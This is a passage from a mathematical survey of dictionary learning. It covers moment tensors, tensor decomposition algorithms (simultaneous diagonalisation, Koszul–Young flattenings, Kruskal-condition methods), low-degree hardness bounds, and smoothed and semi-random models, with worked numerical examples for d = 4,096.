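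Kabashima and colleagues presented their results as conjectures, and the equations turned out to be inexact. In *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising*, Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues (2021) traced the error to correlations that the earlier calculation had neglected. Three of them had worked on that calculation and had noticed the flaw in 2017.

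A series expansion of the solution reproduces the 2014 equations at second order, but its third-order terms do not vanish as the dimensions grow. The expansion was tested on a version with Gaussian factors and noise, where random matrix theory gives the exact answer. The equations meant to track message passing also rely on this second-order approximation, so they do not describe how the algorithm behaves in large systems. This removes the support for the predicted algorithmic threshold of 2m in the example. The claim that recovery is possible as soon as there are enough equations for the unknowns also depends on the approximation, although the count itself does not.

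*Statistical limits of dictionary learning* (2021) proposed a replacement based on random matrix theory. Maillard and colleagues described its formula as conjecturally exact, but nobody had yet solved it numerically for the cases of interest.

Later simulations suggest that a related problem does have a hard phase. *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2024) considers noisy observations of XXᵀ, whose two factors come from the same unknown matrix X. In one phase, the best denoising method ignores the special structure of X. In the other, methods that use this structure can do better, but doing so appears to be computationally hard.

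### Overcomplete dictionaries

A limited literature search found no low-degree lower bound proved directly for overcomplete sparse dictionaries. The search did not cover statistical query or sum-of-squares lower bounds, so some of those may exist.

A lower bound for complete dictionaries would also give one for overcomplete dictionaries, because a simple reduction makes the dictionary larger. Given data y = Ax from a dictionary A with d atoms, the reduction draws m − d random atoms as the columns of a matrix B. For each sample, it draws a sparse code x′ from the same distribution as x and adds Bx′ to y. The new data come from a dictionary with m atoms, the columns of A and B together. A learner for overcomplete dictionaries would return all of them, and discarding the known atoms of B leaves A. For the same d, N and ρ, learning the larger dictionary is therefore at least as hard, as long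 as the learner's guarantee covers the combined dictionary. However, because of the problems with Auddy and Yuan's bound, there is not yet a suitable lower bound for complete dictionaries to start from.

Some overcomplete dictionaries are provably learnable in polynomial time. *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime* (Novikov, 2022) gives a spectral algorithm for dictionaries with the restricted isometry property. It works even when the number of nonzeros s is proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors, provided that d is large enough. The algorithm uses weighted covariance matrices to recover, with high probability, exactly which atoms each sample uses and with which signs. Enough additional samples then make the estimate of A arbitrarily accurate. Any hardness in learning such dictionaries in this range of s can therefore only come from having too few samples. Methods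 that use a fixed moment of the data are also limited in the number of atoms m they can handle, however many samples they have.

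## 2014 to 2026: how many atoms can be recovered from moments

If we know the moments of the data exactly, the sample-size barriers of the earlier sections disappear. But the k-th moment tensor has only dᵏ entries, and when the number of atoms m is too large, different dictionaries produce the same tensor. Known efficient algorithms fail at much smaller values of m.

### From cumulants to tensors

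The kurtosis formula for ICA in the previous section extends to any dictionary whose coefficients are independent and have mean zero. The fourth moment of the data's projection onto a direction w is

E[(w·y)⁴] = Σ E[x_j⁴](a_j·w)⁴ + 3 Σ E[x_j²]E[x_l²](a_j·w)²(a_l·w)²,

where the second sum runs over all j ≠ l. Every other product contains some coefficient to the first power, so it averages to zero. The second sum depends only on the variances, and subtracting three times the squared variance of the projection removes it. The result is the fourth cumulant:

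E[(w·y)⁴] − 3E[(w·y)²]² = Σ κ_j (a_j·w)⁴, where κ_j = E[x_j⁴] − 3E[x_j²]².

Knowing this polynomial for every w is equivalent to knowing the tensor

K = Σ κ_j a_j⊗a_j⊗a_j⊗a_j.

Recovering the atoms from the fourth cumulant K is therefore a tensor decomposition problem. K has rank m if no shorter sum of rank-one terms equals it. Gaussian noise has a fourth cumulant of zero, so it leaves K unchanged whatever the noise covariance.

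If the coefficients have a skewed distribution, for example because they are never negative, the third cumulant gives a similar sum of terms a_j⊗a_j⊗a_j. This tensor has d³ entries instead of d⁴, but fewer atoms can be recovered from it.

The hexagon from the first section shows how a tensor can fail to determine the atoms. If its three atoms have independent coefficients with the same distribution, the fourth cumulant in any direction is proportional to the sum of the fourth powers of that direction's inner products with the atoms. This sum is 1 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 9/8 along a₁ and 0 + 9/16 + 9/16 = 9/8 perpendicular to it. It is the same in every other direction too, so the fourth cumulant gives no more information about the atoms than the covariance. The sum of sixth powers does distinguish the atoms' directions, because it is 33/32 along an atom and 27/32 midway between two neighbouring atom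 lines.

The failure occurs because there are more unknowns than independent entries in the tensor. A symmetric fourth-order tensor in the plane has five independent entries, while three directions and three weights make six unknowns. In d dimensions, the tensor has about d⁴/24 independent entries and each atom adds d unknowns, so K can determine at most about d³/24 atoms.

### Up to d atoms: simultaneous diagonalisation

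When the atoms are linearly independent, eigenvectors are enough to find them. Let T = Σ a_j⊗a_j⊗a_j, and add up its d slices, which are d × d matrices, with the entries of a vector w as weights. The result is

T_w = Σ (a_j·w) a_j a_jᵀ = A D_w Aᵀ,

where D_w is the diagonal matrix of the numbers a_j·w. For two random vectors v and w and an invertible A,

T_v T_w⁻¹ = A D_v D_w⁻¹ A⁻¹.

The eigenvectors of this matrix are the atoms, and the eigenvalues are the ratios (a_j·v)/(a_j·w), which are almost surely all different.

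For example, take a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1), which are not orthogonal. The two slices of T are

T₁ = [2 1; 1 1], T₂ = [1 1; 1 1],

and T₂T₁⁻¹ = [0 1; 0 1]. Its eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 0, and (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.

*Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (Koiran and Oliveira, 2025) states the general theorem for sums of terms u_j⊗v_j⊗w_j. The decomposition is unique, and this method finds it, if the u_j are linearly independent, the v_j are too, and no two w_j are parallel. The method is often called Jennrich's algorithm, although Robert Jennrich did not discover it. It also works for the fourth cumulant, with weights κ_j(a_j·w)² in place of a_j·w.

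The limit is m = d because at most d vectors in d dimensions can be linearly independent. Higher moments raise this limit. We can treat a fifth-order tensor as a d² × d² × d array built from the vectors a_j⊗a_j, a_j⊗a_j and a_j. Since a_j⊗a_j is symmetric, up to d(d+1)/2 such vectors can be linearly independent, or about 8.4 million when d = 4,096.

### Random atoms

Random atoms in high dimension d are nearly orthogonal even when there are many more than d of them, and algorithms can exploit this. *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* (Kothari, Moitra and Wein, 2024) explains that the third-order algorithms rely on the sum Σ (a_j·x)(a_j·y)(a_j·z) being largest when the unit vectors x, y and z are all close to one atom. *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) compares the number of atoms that known algorithms can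 recover with the number up to which the decomposition is unique. The table gives these limits for d = 4,096, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Order k | Known efficient algorithms | Expected efficient limit, d^(k/2) | Uniqueness limit, d^(k−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | d^1.5 = 262,144 | 262,144 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | d² = 16.8 million | 16.8 million | 69 billion |
| 5 | d² = 16.8 million | 1.1 billion | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

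The range between the last two columns is a statistical-computational gap in the number of atoms. Until 2022, the only evidence for it was that nobody had found a better algorithm.

The low-degree method from the earlier sections was difficult to apply because it usually starts by showing that even detection is hard. The natural null distribution here is a Gaussian tensor with the same means and covariances as the random rank-m tensor, but a degree-four polynomial can distinguish the two when m ≪ dᵏ, far beyond the point where the decomposition stops being unique. Hardness of detection therefore cannot explain why the atoms are hard to find.

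Wein instead studied estimation directly. When all atoms have equal weight, nothing singles out one of them as the target for a polynomial. Wein therefore made one atom slightly larger:

T = (1 + δ) a₁⊗…⊗a₁ + Σ a_j⊗…⊗a_j, summed over j = 2, …, m.

The atoms have independent random ±1 entries, and the task is to estimate a₁ from T. For even k, T does not determine the sign of a₁, so the algorithm also receives a tensor of order k − 1.

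Wein proved that the difficulty changes at m = d^(k/2). If m grows like a smaller power of d, some polynomial of degree about log d estimates a₁ with vanishing error. If it grows like a larger power, no polynomial of degree up to dᶜ, for some constant c > 0, does noticeably better than always guessing zero. The lower bound holds even if the algorithm is also given the corresponding tensors of every lower order, as moment-based methods usually are.

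The proof has to bound the correlation between a polynomial f(T) and an entry of a₁. This is difficult because the entries of T are not independent, so there is no simple set of uncorrelated polynomials in them. Wein rewrites f(T) as a polynomial in the independent ±1 entries of the atoms. Different products of distinct entries are uncorrelated, so these products can replace the Hermite polynomials used in the Gaussian calculation.

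The rewriting is a linear map from the coefficients of f to the new ones, and any procedure that undoes this map gives an upper bound on the correlation. Wein's procedure starts with the terms of highest degree. For example, when k = 3 and the degree is two, one product of six atom entries arises only from T₂₃₄T₂₃₅, so its coefficient determines the coefficient of that term in f. The procedure then subtracts the contribution of the terms it has identified and repeats the step for lower degrees.

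The theorem supports the hardness of recovering all the atoms and weights when the weights may take any values between 1 and 1 + δ, because an algorithm that did this could return the atom with the largest weight. This version is natural for dictionary data, since κ_j varies when some atoms are active more often than others. The theorem does not formally cover the ordinary problem, in which all weights are equal.

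The evidence also concerns noisy tensors. If the tensor is exact and δ = 0.1, every entry lies 0.1 above or below an integer, and the direction of this offset gives the sign of the corresponding product of entries of a₁. This method fails when each entry has Gaussian noise with variance well above 1.

The theorem also provides little information about any particular finite d. For k = 4, the explicit lower bound for polynomials of degree D requires m ≥ 4,864·D⁸·d², which exceeds d³ at d = 4,096 even for D = 1. The bound applies only to methods that use moments up to order k, and a learner with enough samples could use higher moments.

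### Third-order tensors with atoms in general position

An algorithm for generic atoms has to work for all choices except a set of measure zero, so it cannot assume that the atoms are nearly orthogonal. At order three, the best efficient algorithms for generic atoms until recently handled at most m = d, while those for random atoms reached d^1.5. Koiran raised the generic limit to 4d/3 in 2024, and Kothari and colleagues then raised it to (2 − ε)d for any fixed ε > 0.

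The method uses a flattening, a rule that turns a tensor into a matrix. Suppose a linear flattening turns every rank-one tensor into a matrix of rank R, and these ranks add, so m atoms give a matrix of rank mR. Dividing that rank by R gives the number of atoms. This can work only if mR is at most the number of rows. For a single slice, R = 1 and the matrix has d rows, so this approach can count up to d atoms.

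An older flattening by Strassen does better. It arranges three slices in a 3d × 3d matrix:

[0 −T₃ T₂; T₃ 0 −T₁; −T₂ T₁ 0].

For a rank-one tensor a⊗b⊗c, slice i is a_i bcᵀ, so the blocks follow the pattern of the 3 × 3 matrix that computes the cross product with (a₁, a₂, a₃). That matrix has rank two instead of three, because the cross product of a vector with itself is zero. So R = 2, and since the flattening has 3d rows, it allows up to 3d/2 atoms.

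Koszul–Young flattenings extend this idea to 2p + 1 slices. They have C(2p+1, p)·d rows and R = C(2p, p), so the limit is

(2 − 1/(p+1)) · d.

The matrix grows quickly with p. Reaching 1.9d takes p = 9 and a matrix with 92,378d rows.

Kothari and colleagues proved that the ranks do add up for generic atoms almost to this limit, and showed how to find the atoms as well as count them:

1. Compute the column space of the flattening, and keep only the vectors in it that are zero outside certain rows. For generic tensors, these vectors form a space spanned by m rank-one matrices, each built from part of a_j and all of b_j.
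2. Use an existing algorithm to find the rank-one matrices in this space.
3. Repeat both steps with the roles of b and c exchanged, and use the shared entries of a_j to match each b_j with its c_j.
4. Solve linear equations for the rest of each a_j.

For a fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in d, but the guarantee is useful only for large tensors. For d = 4,096, the theorem with the best choice of parameters covers 4,913 atoms, about 1.2d, and uses a matrix with about 200 million rows.

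They also showed that flattenings of this type cannot have additive ranks beyond 2d atoms. For arbitrary linear flattenings, they could prove only a limit of about 6d, so the best constant was somewhere between 2 and 6. Lovitz (2026), in *Explicit tensors beyond the linear flattening barrier*, settled this by proving that no linear flattening can get past

2d − 2 + 2/(d+1).

Lovitz worked out the proof with GPT-6 Astra. The proof applies a flattening, suitably rescaled, to a random rank-one tensor and bounds the average sums of the second and fourth powers of the resulting matrix's singular values. These bounds rule out a very low rank, so some rank-one tensor must give a matrix whose rank is at least about 1/(2d) of the largest rank the flattening can produce. With more than about 2d such terms, the rank of the summed matrix therefore cannot equal the sum of the individual ranks.

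This argument does not apply to nonlinear flattenings. In *Nonlinear methods for tensors*, Doležálek and Michałek (2026) constructed flattenings whose entries are quadratic in the tensor and showed that they detect differences that the known linear ones miss. These flattenings test border rank, the smallest m for which sums of m rank-one terms come arbitrarily close to the tensor, but they do not give an algorithm for finding the terms. Kothari and colleagues had also proved that if the entries are polynomials of a fixed degree, ranks can add up for at most a constant times d atoms, where the constant depends on the degree. Neither result rules out a flattening whose rank reveals the number of atoms in some other way.

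### Repeated atoms and Kruskal's condition

The (2 − ε)d algorithm assumes that the vectors a_j, b_j and c_j are generic and unrelated, but a moment tensor in dictionary learning uses the same atom three times. Such symmetric tensors have measure zero among all tensors, so the algorithm's guarantee does not cover them. Kothari and colleagues left this case open.

An older uniqueness theorem does cover it. Kruskal proved in 1977 that the decomposition is unique if

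2m ≤ k_a + k_b + k_c − 2,

where k_a is the largest number such that every set of k_a of the vectors a_j is linearly independent, and k_b and k_c are defined likewise. For a dictionary, all three numbers equal the spark minus one. If every d atoms are linearly independent, the condition becomes m ≤ 3d/2 − 1, or 6,143 atoms for d = 4,096.

In 2014, Bhaskara and colleagues offered $100 for settling whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for tensor decomposition under the Kruskal condition. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026) gives a randomised one that assumes exact arithmetic.

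For a third-order tensor, the algorithm places the vectors a_j, b_j and c_j in separate blocks of a 3d-dimensional space. It combines the tensor with a random vector p to get a 3d × 3d antisymmetric matrix, to which each term contributes a matrix of rank two. It then chooses a vector q that this 3d × 3d matrix sends to zero and repeats the construction with q. Each term contributes the same rank-two matrix as before, multiplied by a new factor. As in simultaneous diagonalisation, the "ratio" of the two 3d × 3d matrices separates the terms, but each term has a two-dimensional eigenspace instead of a single eigenvector.

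Sivan proved that the algorithm works under a weaker condition due to Lovitz and Petrov. For a third-order moment tensor, it requires every set S of two or more atoms to satisfy

3 · rank(A[S]) ≥ 2|S| + 2,

where A[S] contains only the atoms in S. No two atoms may be parallel and no three may lie in a plane, but five atoms may share a four-dimensional space. Checking Kruskal's condition is NP-hard because it involves the spark, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm can check the Lovitz–Petrov condition. After finding a dictionary, one can therefore verify the condition and so prove that no other set of m atoms gives the same tensor.

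Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, showed that under Kruskal's condition a tensor's border rank equals its rank, so fewer atoms cannot approximate it arbitrarily well. This matters because a tensor estimated from data is only approximately right.

| Order three, d = 4,096 | Limit on m | Number of atoms |
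|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous diagonalisation | d | 4,096 |
| Koiran, generic | 4d/3 | 5,461 |
| Sivan, including repeated atoms | 3d/2 − 1 | 6,143 |
| Kothari and colleagues, generic, for large d | (2 − ε)d | Below 8,192 |
| Random atoms | About d^1.5 | About 262,144 |

The 2026 algorithm thus extends what is possible for structured atoms, but it still recovers at most a constant times d of them. No efficient algorithm for recovering more than d^(k/2) random atoms appears to have been published by November 2026.

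### Why the fourth order allows far more atoms

At order four, efficient algorithms can handle a constant times d² generic atoms, which is the same power of d as for random ones. The reason is that a simple rearrangement already gives a large matrix. Written as a d² × d² matrix, the fourth cumulant is

Σ κ_j (a_j⊗a_j)(a_j⊗a_j)ᵀ.

If the vectors a_j⊗a_j are linearly independent, the column space of this matrix is their span. Reshaping each vector in that space into a d × d matrix gives all matrices of the form

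Z = Σ c_j a_j a_jᵀ.

The atoms themselves correspond to matrices of rank one, so the task is to find the rank-one matrices in this space.

A matrix has rank at most one exactly when all its 2 × 2 minors are zero. Each of these minors of Z is a quadratic polynomial in the coefficients c_j. Because each a_j a_jᵀ has rank one, the polynomial has no c_j² terms, only products c_j c_l with j ≠ l. If setting the minors to zero gives enough independent equations, all these products must be zero, so at most one c_j is nonzero. The only rank-one matrices in the space are then multiples of the individual matrices a_j a_jᵀ.

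There are m(m−1)/2 products and at most d²(d²−1)/12 independent minors, so this argument can work only up to about 0.41d² atoms, or about 6.8 million for d = 4,096. In the plane, the only minor is the determinant, so the argument covers two atoms but not the three of the hexagon.

Signal-processing researchers developed methods of this kind to separate more signals than they had sensors. *Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension* (2025) cites a 2007 paper on this problem by De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso, which uses fourth-order cumulants. Kothari and colleagues group the 2007 method with the FOOBI algorithm and its variants, and ask whether some method could reach (1 − ε)d² for general fourth-order tensors.

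These methods run in polynomial time but need a lot of memory. For d = 4,096, the full fourth-order tensor has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, and storing each in four bytes would take about 1.1 petabytes. Symmetry reduces this by a factor of about 24.

### Interference between atoms

A simpler calculation of how non-Gaussian the data look along an atom also gives the limit of about d². Let the atoms be random unit vectors, with m much larger than d, and let the coefficients be Bernoulli–Gaussian, nonzero with small probability ρ and with variance 1 when nonzero. Each coefficient then has variance ρ and fourth cumulant 3ρ(1 − ρ), or about 3ρ.

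Project the data onto a₁. A different random atom has an inner product with a₁ whose square averages 1/d and whose fourth power averages about 3/d². Adding up the contributions of all m atoms gives

variance ≈ ρm/d,

fourth cumulant ≈ 3ρ(1 + 3m/d²).

In the second line, the 1 comes from a₁ itself and 3m/d² from all the other atoms. Dividing the fourth cumulant by the squared variance gives the standardised value, which is the excess kurtosis:

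3d²/(m²ρ) + 9/(mρ).

The first term is the atom's own signal. The second is background from interference, which is about the same in a direction unrelated to any atom. The signal is d²/(3m) times the background for any ρ, so it dominates only when m is well below d²/3, which is about 5.6 million for d = 4,096.

The next table uses s = ρm = 50 active atoms per sample, which keeps the background at 9/50 = 0.18.

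| Atoms m, for d = 4,096 and s = 50 | Signal along an atom | Background | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 15.4 | 0.18 | 85 |
| 262,144 (d^1.5) | 3.8 | 0.18 | 21 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 5.3 |
| 5.6 million (d²/3) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 16.8 million (d²) | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Recovery can still be possible when the background is larger than the signal, because the background is nearly the same in all directions and can be subtracted. Only its variation between directions can hide an atom. Before multiplication by 3ρ, the atom contributes 1 to the fourth cumulant, while the background along a fixed direction has a standard deviation of about √(96m)/d². At m = d²/3 this is only 0.0014, so confirming that a given direction is an atom would be easy.

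Finding that direction is harder. A spectral method looks for an atom among the eigenvectors of the d² × d² matrix above, but these eigenvectors need not have the form w⊗w. After we subtract the average, the matrix still has random eigenvalues of size roughly 2√(2m)/d, which exceed a single atom's contribution of 1 once m is above about d²/8. An exhaustive search avoids most of this noise because it considers only vectors of the form w⊗w, but it takes exponential time.

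## 2014 to 2025: smoothed and semi-random models

The NP-hardness proofs use data that encode a graph, and a slight change to the data could destroy the encoding. Many guarantees for efficient algorithms instead assume random atoms and random supports. Random atoms in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and some algorithms depend on this. But a real dictionary may contain similar atoms, such as image edges at neighbouring angles, and some atoms may usually appear together.

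Two intermediate models let an adversary choose most of the problem and leave a small part random. In smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng developed to explain why some algorithms do well on realistic inputs, the adversary chooses the atoms and a small random perturbation then moves each one. In the semi-random model of dictionary learning, a small fraction of the samples have random supports and the adversary chooses the supports of the rest.

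### An adversary chooses the atoms

The adversary chooses unit vectors a₁, …, a_m, and each a_j then becomes a_j + γg_j, where the entries of g_j are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. The perturbation has length about γ. If γ = 0.01, two atoms with an inner product of 0.9 still have an inner product of about 0.9 after the perturbation, so a smoothed dictionary can be far from orthogonal.

Even a small perturbation removes exact coincidences. Suppose that four atoms lie in one plane at angles of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, and that their coefficients are independent with the same distribution. As in the hexagon example, the fourth cumulant is the same in every direction of the plane, so it cannot determine the atoms. Their tensor squares also satisfy

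a₁⊗a₁ + a₃⊗a₃ = a₂⊗a₂ + a₄⊗a₄,

which breaks simultaneous diagonalisation of flattened higher moments, because that method needs linearly independent squares.

In a high-dimensional space, the perturbation pushes the four atoms out of the plane in four nearly perpendicular directions, so the two sides of the equation differ. With weights of ±1/2, which form a unit vector, the difference has length about √2·γ, or 0.014 for γ = 0.01. In exact arithmetic, any nonzero difference would be enough, but when the moments are estimated from samples, a difference of 0.014 can multiply the errors by about 70. A useful theorem therefore has to bound how close the squares come to being linearly dependent.

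Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues (2013) proved such a bound in *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions*. It applies to two sets of m vectors in d dimensions, perturbed independently, and the d² × m matrix whose columns are the products x_j⊗y_j. If m is at most d²/2, the smallest singular value of this matrix is at least γ²/d^O(1), except with probability exp(−√d). For d = 4,096, this probability is below 10⁻²⁷. Without the perturbation, the products are guaranteed to be linearly independent only up to about m = 2d, even if every d vectors in each set are linearly independent. A moment tensor repeats the same atom instead of using two independently perturbed vectors, and a remark in the paper extends the key step to this case by splitting the coordinates into groups.

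The rest of the algorithm applies simultaneous diagonalisation to an order-k tensor flattened to order three. The table gives the number of atoms the smoothed guarantees allow.

| Order k | Atoms allowed | For d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | d/2 | 2,048 |
| 4, with the sum-of-squares method below | d²/10 | 1.7 million |
| 5 or 6 | d²/2 | 8.4 million |
| 7 or 8 | d³/2 | 34 billion |

If the coefficients are symmetric around zero, all odd cumulants vanish, so a dictionary learner would need order six to reach d²/2.

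The method achieves a final error of ε if the errors in the tensor's entries are at most ε(γ/d)^(3ᵏ). For any fixed k this is polynomial in d and γ, so a polynomial number of samples is enough to estimate the moments. But the permitted error is far too small for practical use. At order five the exponent is 243, and for d = 4,096 and γ = 0.01 the permitted error is about 10⁻¹³⁶⁴ times ε. It is this small largely because the proof is general. Order five needs only products of two vectors, for which the bound above is far better.

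*Small Ball Probabilities for Simple Random Tensors* (2024) reduced the dependence on γ. Its algorithm runs in time polynomial in d^((k−1)/2)/(γᵏδ) and fails with probability about δm, ignoring logarithms. The exponent of 1/γ inside the polynomial is k, where it was previously exponential in k, but a smaller chance of failure requires a longer running time. Bhaskara and colleagues had deliberately avoided that trade-off. It matters because a real dictionary corresponds to a single draw of the perturbation, and a user with an unlucky draw cannot redraw it. *Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons* (2018) showed that the perturbation can be discrete instead of Gaussian.

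### Why a little randomness is enough

The product x⊗y has d² entries but is computed from only 2d random numbers, so standard results about random matrices with independent entries do not apply. Bhaskara and colleagues instead measured the distance from each product to the span of the others. The smallest of these distances is at most √m times the smallest singular value, so a lower bound on the distances also gives one on that singular value.

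If m ≤ d²/2, the orthogonal complement V of the other products has dimension at least d²/2. V does not depend on the perturbations of x and y, so we can treat it as fixed and ask whether x⊗y has a noticeable component in it. Each vector in V can be written as a d × d matrix M, and its inner product with x⊗y is xᵀMy. The proof selects about √d such matrices whose columns point in sufficiently different directions, and stacks the rows xᵀM₁, xᵀM₂, … into a matrix Q. The perturbation of x ensures that Q has many singular values that are not tiny. For x⊗y to have almost no component in V, y would have to be almost perpendicular to all the right singular vectors corresponding to these values. The perturbation of y makes the probability of this about exp(−√d).

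*New Tools for Smoothed Analysis* (Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues, 2024) gives another proof. A common way to bound a smallest singular value is to check a fine grid of combinations of the columns. With d²/4 columns, the grid has about exp(d²/4) points, but the randomness in one column only reduces the chance of failure at each point to about exp(−d), which is too large for so many checks. The chance of failure is much smaller for combinations that spread their weight over many columns, because the randomness of all those columns contributes. Combinations concentrated on a few columns have less randomness, but a grid for them needs fewer points. The proof uses a hierarchy of grids to balance the number of points against the chance of failure.

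With the same tools, an efficient algorithm can certify that a perturbed space of d × d matrices, with dimension up to a constant times d², contains no unit matrix close to rank one. An earlier version of the paper also claimed a smoothed guarantee for decomposing sums of cubes of quadratic polynomials, but the corrected version withdraws it because of an error in the proof.

### Fourth-order and third-order tensors

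The fourth cumulant is easier to estimate than the sixth, so recovering as many atoms from the fourth as from the sixth would help. The FOOBI algorithm does this for exact tensors by looking for rank-one matrices in the span of the squares a_j⊗a_j, but nobody had shown that it tolerates noise. Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016) gave a robust version for m up to d²/10 in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*.

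When the tensor is exact, the 2 × 2 minors of a rank-one matrix Σ c_j a_j a_jᵀ are zero, so every product c_j c_l with j ≠ l is zero if the equations are independent. When the tensor is noisy, the minors are only known to be small, but the products must still be small if the equations are well conditioned. Ma and colleagues showed that sum-of-squares programs can use this argument, and that for smoothed atoms the relevant condition number is polynomial in d and 1/γ except with exponentially small probability. The relative error in the atoms is then at most proportional to the tensor error times this condition number.

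Better algorithms are unlikely to handle more than d² atoms, up to logarithmic factors. Wein's low-degree bound places the hardness threshold for noisy fourth-order tensors with random atoms near d². This evidence also applies to smoothed atoms, because the adversary may start with random ones.

For third-order tensors, known algorithms can handle far more random atoms than smoothed ones. Algorithms for random atoms handle about d^1.5 atoms, but they rely on the tensor's largest values lying near the atoms. If an adversary puts many atoms in a narrow cone, the largest value may lie along the cone's axis instead, and a small perturbation does not change that. Ma and colleagues left open whether a third-order tensor with even d^1.01 smoothed atoms can be decomposed.

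The later algorithm of Kothari and colleagues handles almost 2d generic atoms, but its analysis assumes an exact tensor and exact eigenvalues. A proof that it tolerates noise would also have to show that its subroutine for finding rank-one matrices in a given space tolerates noise. The 2024 certificate above is robust and addresses a related task, but it applies to spaces that contain no rank-one matrices, whereas the decomposition algorithm has to find them.

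### An adversary chooses the supports

The smoothed guarantees still require independent coefficients, because without independence the cumulant is not a sum with one term per atom. When atoms tend to appear together, methods based on pairs can return false atoms.

One such method, by Arora and colleagues, picks two samples u and v and averages (y·u)(y·v)yyᵀ over the data. If u and v have exactly one atom a in common and the supports are random, the average is close to a multiple of aaᵀ, so its leading eigenvector is close to a. If u and v have two atoms in common, the average should have two large eigenvalues, and the method discards the pair.

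Now suppose that the atoms are orthonormal, that coefficients are 0 or ±1 with independent signs, and that u and v share a₁ and a₂ with matching signs. Let p be the probability that a₁ is active, let a₂ have the same probability, and let r be the probability that both are active. On these two atoms, the average is the matrix

[p+r 2r; 2r p+r].

Its eigenvalues are p + 3r along a₁ + a₂ and p − r along a₁ − a₂. For p = 1%, the two cases look like this:

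| Supports | r | Eigenvalue along a₁ + a₂ | Eigenvalue along a₁ − a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 0.0103 | 0.0099 |
| a₂ active in 90% of the samples with a₁ | 0.9% | 0.037 | 0.001 |

In the second case the matrix is nearly rank one, so the method accepts a₁ + a₂ as an atom.

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan designed an algorithm for data of this kind in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*. In their semi-random model, a fraction β of the samples have random supports of size about s. An adversary sees these supports and then chooses any supports of size at most s for the other samples. The nonzero values remain random, for example ±1 with equal probability. The adversary's samples are still sparse combinations of the atoms, so they cannot remove information, but they can outnumber the random samples by a polynomial factor and dominate every average.

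The main new tool tests whether a unit vector z is close to an atom by computing |z·y| for every sample y. If z is an atom and the coefficients are 0 or ±1, almost all the values are near 0 or 1, because the other atoms in each sample are nearly perpendicular to z and have random signs. For the false atom (a₁ + a₂)/√2 in the example, the value is 0 or 1.41 when both atoms are active and 0.71 when only one is, so the test rejects it.

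A vector z that has a small inner product with every atom could be harder to reject, because z·y is a sum of many small terms with random signs. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan proved that if such a sum is near ±1 with probability p, its absolute value is between about 1/6 and 1/2 with probability at least a constant fraction of p. So the histogram for such a vector cannot have a peak at 1 and nothing between 0 and 1. The test works for s up to d divided by a power of log m.

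The algorithm also has to produce candidates for the test. It takes a fixed number of samples u₁, u₂, …, at least 15 in the proof, and computes the average of

(y·u₁)(y·u₂)⋯(y·u₁₅) y.

If all 15 samples come from the random portion and contain the same frequent atom with the same sign, this average has a good chance of pointing almost exactly along the atom. The random samples are not labeled, so the algorithm tries all choices and discards those that fail the test. This finds the atoms that appear most often. A linear program then reweights the data so that an atom not yet found becomes the most frequent, and the search starts again.

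For dictionaries with low coherence, the algorithm recovers every atom to any inverse-polynomial accuracy in polynomial time. The sparsity s can be as large as √d, up to factors that depend on log m, the coherence and the overcompleteness. The random fraction β can be as small as one over a polynomial in d and m. A smaller β requires more samples but doesn't change the allowed sparsity or the accuracy. If all the supports are random, a version of the algorithm handles s up to about d^(2/3). For d = 4,096, the two limits are 64 and 256, ignoring the other factors.

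The running time is polynomial but impractical, since a data set of 1,000 samples already contains about 7 × 10³² sets of 15 samples.

### Supports that hide the dictionary

With no random samples at all, the supports can make recovery impossible. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan gave an example with four orthonormal atoms a₁, …, a₄. Each sample uses exactly two of them, every pair is equally likely, and the coefficients are ±1. Now define four other orthonormal vectors:

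b₁ = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/2, b₂ = (a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)/2,

b₃ = (a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄)/2, b₄ = (a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄)/2.

Then a₁ + a₂ = b₁ + b₂, a₁ − a₂ = b₃ + b₄, and so on. There are 24 possible data vectors, and each is a signed sum of two of the a's and also of two of the b's. Both dictionaries give the same distribution with equally sparse codes, so no amount of data or computation can distinguish them. Combining many such blocks produces a family of indistinguishable dictionaries whose size is exponential in s.

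Every pair of atoms appears together in a sixth of the samples, but no three ever do. For ±1 coefficients, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan proved that a polynomial number of samples determines the dictionary if every three atoms appear together in at least an inverse-polynomial fraction of the samples. The result holds for s up to d divided by a power of log m, provided that the dictionary nearly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. Their proof uses an exponential-time procedure that runs a version of the test on every direction in a fine grid. They left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists under the same conditions.

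The example also shows what dependence does to the moments. If the signs are independent but the supports are not, the fourth cumulant in a direction w is

Σ κ_j (a_j·w)⁴ + 3 Σ Cov(x_j², x_l²)(a_j·w)²(a_l·w)²,

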